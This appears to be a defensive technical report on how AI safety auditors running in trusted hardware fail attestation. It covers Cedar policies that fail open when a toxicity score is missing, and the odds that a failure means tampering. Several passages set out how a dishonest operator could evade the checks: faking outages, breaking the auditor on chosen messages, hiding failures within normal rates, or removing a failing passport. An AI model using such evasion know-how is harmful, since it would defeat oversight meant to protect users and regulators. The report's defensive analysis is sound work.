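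Prem, which runs language models in TEEs, uses the same `AttestationError` when the gateway rejects a customer's invalid API key before attestation can finish and when attestation itself fails. Prem provides a function that distinguishes the two cases, and its instructions are to call that function first. Its software retries after temporary network errors, up to four attempts in total, and never sends the prompt if attestation fails.

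*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes plainer labels for non-specialists. A platform is "attested" if its evidence matches the reference values, "contested" if the evidence contradicts them, and "expired" if the evidence or something it depends on is out of date. Sokolov tested the labels on a software imitation of a TPM, using a simplified verifier. The verifier labeled a good quote "attested", a changed model measurement "contested", and an old quote sent in reply to a new nonce "expired". It also rejected a genuine quote paired with a different output.

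"Contested" is useful because it reports a discrepancy without accusing anyone. "Expired" is riskier because it makes a possible deception sound like a routine lapse. In Sokolov's test, the expired quote was a replay, which is what a company would send if it had replaced the auditor and kept a quote from the genuine one. None of his three labels covers a check that never finished because a certificate service was down.

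Phala handles unfinished checks better. For firmware, its system reports a statement about the platform as confirmed if the evidence is up to date, refuted if the evidence is old, and unknown if the evidence is missing. When an attestation fails, a regulator would need to know at least whether the evidence contradicted the approved program or nobody managed to complete the check.

### The chance of tampering

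Suppose someone tampers with the auditor in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and attestation detects this 99% of the time. Suppose also that 1 in 200 honest sessions fails attestation for an ordinary reason, such as an expired certificate. These rates are only illustrative, since Lucid publishes no figures. In a million sessions, they give:

| | Sessions | Failed attestations |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 100 | 99 |
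| Honest | 999,900 | About 5,000 |

The chance of tampering after a failure is therefore

99 / (99 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

An attestation failure raises the probability of tampering almost 200-fold, but an innocent cause is still far more likely. The regulator has good reason to investigate but no basis yet for an accusation.

The chance that a failure means tampering depends heavily on how common tampering is. If the regulator has caught the company before and estimates that 1 in 100 sessions involves tampering, that chance rises to about 67%.

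Knowing the cause of the failure can matter just as much. Suppose only 250 of the 5,000 honest failures are measurement mismatches, while all 99 detected cases of tampering are. The chance of tampering after a mismatch is then 99 in 349, or 28%. If the developer can match 225 of the 250 honest mismatches to updates it forgot to register, the chance for the remaining mismatches is 99 in 124, or 80%. A perfect detector would help much less, because raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% leaves the chance of tampering after a failure of any kind at about 2%.

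A dishonest company that expects the regulator to excuse network failures could block the verifier's connection to the chip maker and report an outage instead of sending a quote with the wrong measurement. So the regulator can't assume that a network failure is harmless, even if most are.

Repeated failures are harder to interpret because many honest faults persist. An auditor with an unregistered update, for example, will fail every time until someone registers it. If half of all honest failures persist like this, the chance of tampering after two failures in a row is about 4%. If honest failures were independent, two in a row would happen in 1 in 40,000 honest sessions, and the chance of tampering would be about 80%.

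The pattern of failures across machines is more informative. If auditors at a hundred unrelated companies fail within the same ten minutes, the likely cause is an outage in a service they all depend on or an expired certificate they share, and the chance of tampering at any one of them falls well below 2%. A shared outage can't explain failures at only one company. The regulator needs reports from other companies to tell these cases apart, because a single company's log shows the same error in both.

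### When the list of claims is empty

Lucid doesn't specify what its gateway does after an auditor returns an error. The gateway might reject the user's message, or it might continue with the other auditors' claims, in which case the outcome depends on the company's policy.

Lucid's customers write their policies in Cedar, an open-source language created by AWS. A Cedar policy is a set of rules that permit or forbid requests. The sample safety policy in Lucid's *Policy as Code (Cedar)* has a rule that forbids prompts with a toxicity score above 0.7, similar rules for other dangers, and a last rule that permits everything else.

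For each request, Cedar evaluates every rule as true, false or an error, and then decides as follows:

1. If any forbid rule is true, deny the request.
2. Otherwise, if any permit rule is true, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, and a rule that refers to a missing claim produces one. If the toxicity auditor fails and the other auditors find nothing wrong, Lucid's sample policy therefore lets the message through:

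| Toxicity score | Forbid rule | Last permit rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | False | True | Allow |
| 0.85 | True | True | Deny |
| Missing | Error, so Cedar skips it | True | Allow |

A prompt that would have scored 0.85 reaches the chatbot because nobody scored it. One Cloud Please's blog post *Cedar* (2023) shows the same behaviour with a rule meant to block connections to an administrator's system from outside a certain network. When the request omitted the value identifying the network, Cedar skipped the rule and allowed the connection.

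Cedar's designers chose this behaviour deliberately. They considered denying every request that triggered an error, but worried that an application with 100 working rules might refuse everyone because of a mistake in the 101st. Cedar reports the errors along with its decision, so an application can overrule an "allow". Skipping the faulty rule is still the only option in the 2026 source code, and according to a comment there, Cedar decides as if that rule did not exist.

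That is reasonable for an ordinary application but suits an auditor badly, because here a missing score usually means a safety check didn't happen. Lucid's gateway could inspect the reported errors and refuse the request. It may do so, since Lucid's troubleshooting page lists missing claims alongside "Requests blocked unexpectedly", but the page doesn't describe the gateway's behaviour.

The usual way to prevent these errors can make matters worse. Cedar recommends testing whether an optional value exists before using it. Applied to the toxicity rule, the condition becomes

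`context.claims has toxic_content && context.claims.toxic_content > 0.7`

If the score is missing, this condition is false, so the rule doesn't forbid anything and Cedar still allows the message. The only difference is that Cedar no longer reports an error, which removes the one sign that something went wrong. The company needs a separate rule that forbids any request where

`!(context.claims has toxic_content)`

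It could also drop the last permit rule and allow only prompts with a score of 0.7 or less. A missing score would then make Cedar skip the permit rule and deny the request by default. Lucid's *Cedar Policy Authoring Guide* recommends starting with no default permission, but a complete sample policy in the guide ends by permitting everything that the earlier rules don't forbid.

Rules that combine two claims are harder to test. One of Lucid's examples forbids a prompt if it has both a high risk of hidden instructions and a high toxicity score. Cedar checks the conditions in order and stops at the first false one. If the toxicity score is missing, a harmless prompt causes no error, because Cedar never reaches the second condition. A prompt with a high risk of hidden instructions causes an error, so Cedar skips the rule on the prompts where it matters. A developer who tests only with harmless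 prompts won't see the problem.

Cedar has a validator that looks for such mistakes before a policy goes into use. According to Cedar, it warns when a rule uses an optional value without first checking that it is present. Whether it would help here depends on Lucid's schema, the file that describes what each request contains. Lucid's schema reference marks some values as optional, such as the session ID, but doesn't specify whether individual claims are. If claims are optional, the validator should flag many of Lucid's own sample rules. If Lucid treats them as required, the validator will accept the rules, but they will still fail whenever an auditor returns nothing.

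Denying every request with a missing claim could also block legitimate responses. Lucid describes a gateway that evaluates the policy once before the prompt reaches the model and again when the response comes back. In its example, the second evaluation receives a toxicity score but no new score for hidden instructions. If the gateway doesn't carry over the earlier claims, a rule that always required both scores would block every response. Each rule for missing claims should therefore state which of the two evaluations it applies to.

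Before launch, the developer can use Lucid's command-line tool to test the policy against a file of sample claims. They can delete `toxic_content` from the file and confirm that the policy denies the request. This tests only the policy, so the developer should also make a running auditor return `TEE_ATTESTATION_FAILED` and check whether the gateway lets the prompt through.

The regulator may have trouble telling afterwards that an auditor failed. Lucid's signed record has fields for claims, the decision and its reasons, but none for failed auditors. If the gateway allows a message without a toxicity score, the record may look just like one from a chatbot that never had a toxicity auditor. The regulator should keep its own list of the claims it expects and treat a record missing any of them as incomplete.

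### Refusing, degrading or logging

A system fails closed if it refuses requests when a check breaks, and fails open if it lets them through. Between the two, a system can keep working with fewer functions.

| Response | Benefit | Cost | How a dishonest host could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the message | Nothing passes without a check | Honest faults interrupt the service | Cause outages, then argue for removing the auditor |
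| Degrade the service | Low-risk uses continue | Someone has to decide in advance what is low-risk | Push harmful requests into the low-risk category |
| Log and continue | Users notice nothing | Messages pass without a check | Break the auditor whenever a score would be inconvenient |

Developers disagree about the right default. The guardrail library described in Mend's *Error handling* lets a request continue by default if a guardrail crashes, and reports in the result that the guardrail failed to run. Mend calls this mode "fail-safe", although it protects only the service's availability. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, also uses Cedar but takes the opposite approach, refusing to let an agent use a tool unless a rule permits it.

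With the rates in the earlier example, a system that fails closed would turn away 5,000 honest sessions to stop 99 tampered ones. A regulator may accept that more readily for a chatbot that gives medical advice than for one that tracks parcels. An hour-long outage at a certificate service would also stop every chatbot that needed a new check during that hour.

A short grace period would reduce the disruption. Prem reuses a successful attestation for 30 seconds before it checks again. Lucid's gateway could keep accepting an auditor for a few minutes after a network failure if the auditor still held the key from its last successful attestation. It shouldn't allow a grace period after a measurement mismatch, because a mismatch suggests that the auditor is running a different program.

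The *Fail-closed behavior guide*, from a small open-source project, gives an example of degrading. When the system can't record any more audit events, it refuses actions that are high-risk or change data but still allows low-risk reads. A chatbot without a working toxicity auditor could similarly answer from a fixed list of replies about opening hours and deliveries, and pass everything else to a person.

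Logging the failure takes the least effort of the possible responses and is the easiest to abuse. Suppose the chatbot receives 20,000 messages a day, and 1 in 200 fails attestation for innocent reasons. The regulator would expect about 100 failures a day, typically varying by about 10 by chance. If the company made attestation fail for 10 chosen messages a day, the daily total would look normal. Over 30 days, this would add 300 failures to an expected 3,000, while chance would typically account for a difference of only about 55. The regulator could detect this if it knew the rate of innocent failures and the failures were independent. But outages come in bursts, which would make the extra failures much easier to hide.

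The regulator could learn more by having the company keep the unscored messages, encrypted, so that the auditor can score them once it works again. If 1% of ordinary messages are abusive but 20% of the unscored ones are, the fault is unlikely to be random. Late scoring can't undo harm from a reply a user has already read, but it removes most of the benefit of breaking the auditor on purpose, as long as the company can't delete the messages first.

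The people who rely on the audit may also not learn of a failure for a long time. According to Lucid's *AI Passports*, a passport is valid for 30 days by default. If the auditor passes on 1 September and fails on 2 September, the first passport may look valid until October. Lucid's guide describes how passports expire but no way to withdraw one early.

Lucid's planned browser extension would show a red badge when a website's passport fails verification and no badge when the website has no passport. A company whose passport fails could remove the warning by taking the passport down, and users would then see no difference between its website and the many that never had a passport. A regulator that requires attestation should therefore treat a missing passport as a failure.

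### Passing without any hardware

An auditor can also pass attestation without a TEE. In Lucid's mock mode for developers, ordinary software replaces both the component that signs and the service that verifies. The replacements use the same message formats as the real ones, and the same Cedar engine makes the decisions, so a program written on a laptop should run unchanged in production.

The identical formats make it easy to mistake a mock pass for a real one. Lucid switches mock mode on automatically for local test systems, and an operator can also select it with the environment variable `TEE_PROVIDER`. A passport from mock mode should contain `hardware_attested: false`, but the passport format Lucid publishes for other developers has no such field. Software written to that format might check Lucid's signature and the expiry date but not the flag.

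Other developers' test tools have the same problem. For example, the software package *vta-service 0.6.0* can generate imitation attestation reports that have the correct structure but contain hashes in place of hardware signatures. A verifier that checked only the structure would accept these reports, although a comment in the package's code warns against treating them as authentic.

A verifier that follows the certificates back to the chip maker will reject a mock quote. An auditor left in mock mode by accident will therefore fail attestation, and the gateway may report `TEE_ATTESTATION_FAILED`. The remedy is to move the auditor to a machine with a TEE, but the error's definition doesn't mention this fix.

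Mock mode can also hide mistakes in how the gateway handles failures. If the mock attestation always succeeds, the developer may never see an empty list of claims before launch, and may not learn whether the chatbot stops or carries on without a toxicity score until a real attestation fails.

### What Lucid could add

Lucid could make the error much more useful without changing its format, because every error message already has room for extra details. For a timeout, Lucid's example uses this space to record the time limit. For a failed attestation, it could hold:

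- the component that failed and the verifier that checked it
- whether the verifier finished the check
- the specific cause, such as a wrong nonce or an outdated firmware version
- the measurement received and the one expected
- the time of the check and the nonce

Prem advises its customers to keep a similar record of each attestation, including the policy version and the reason for the decision, but to leave out prompts and secrets. The regulator would also want the rejected quote itself. A valid signature on the quote would prove that the error described it accurately, and if the signature was invalid, the chip maker could investigate.

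Lucid also needs to define what the gateway does when it receives the error, and to include the error in the signed record. If each company decides how its gateway responds, two chatbots could have the same auditor and the same attestation failure, yet one could refuse every message while the other answers them all.
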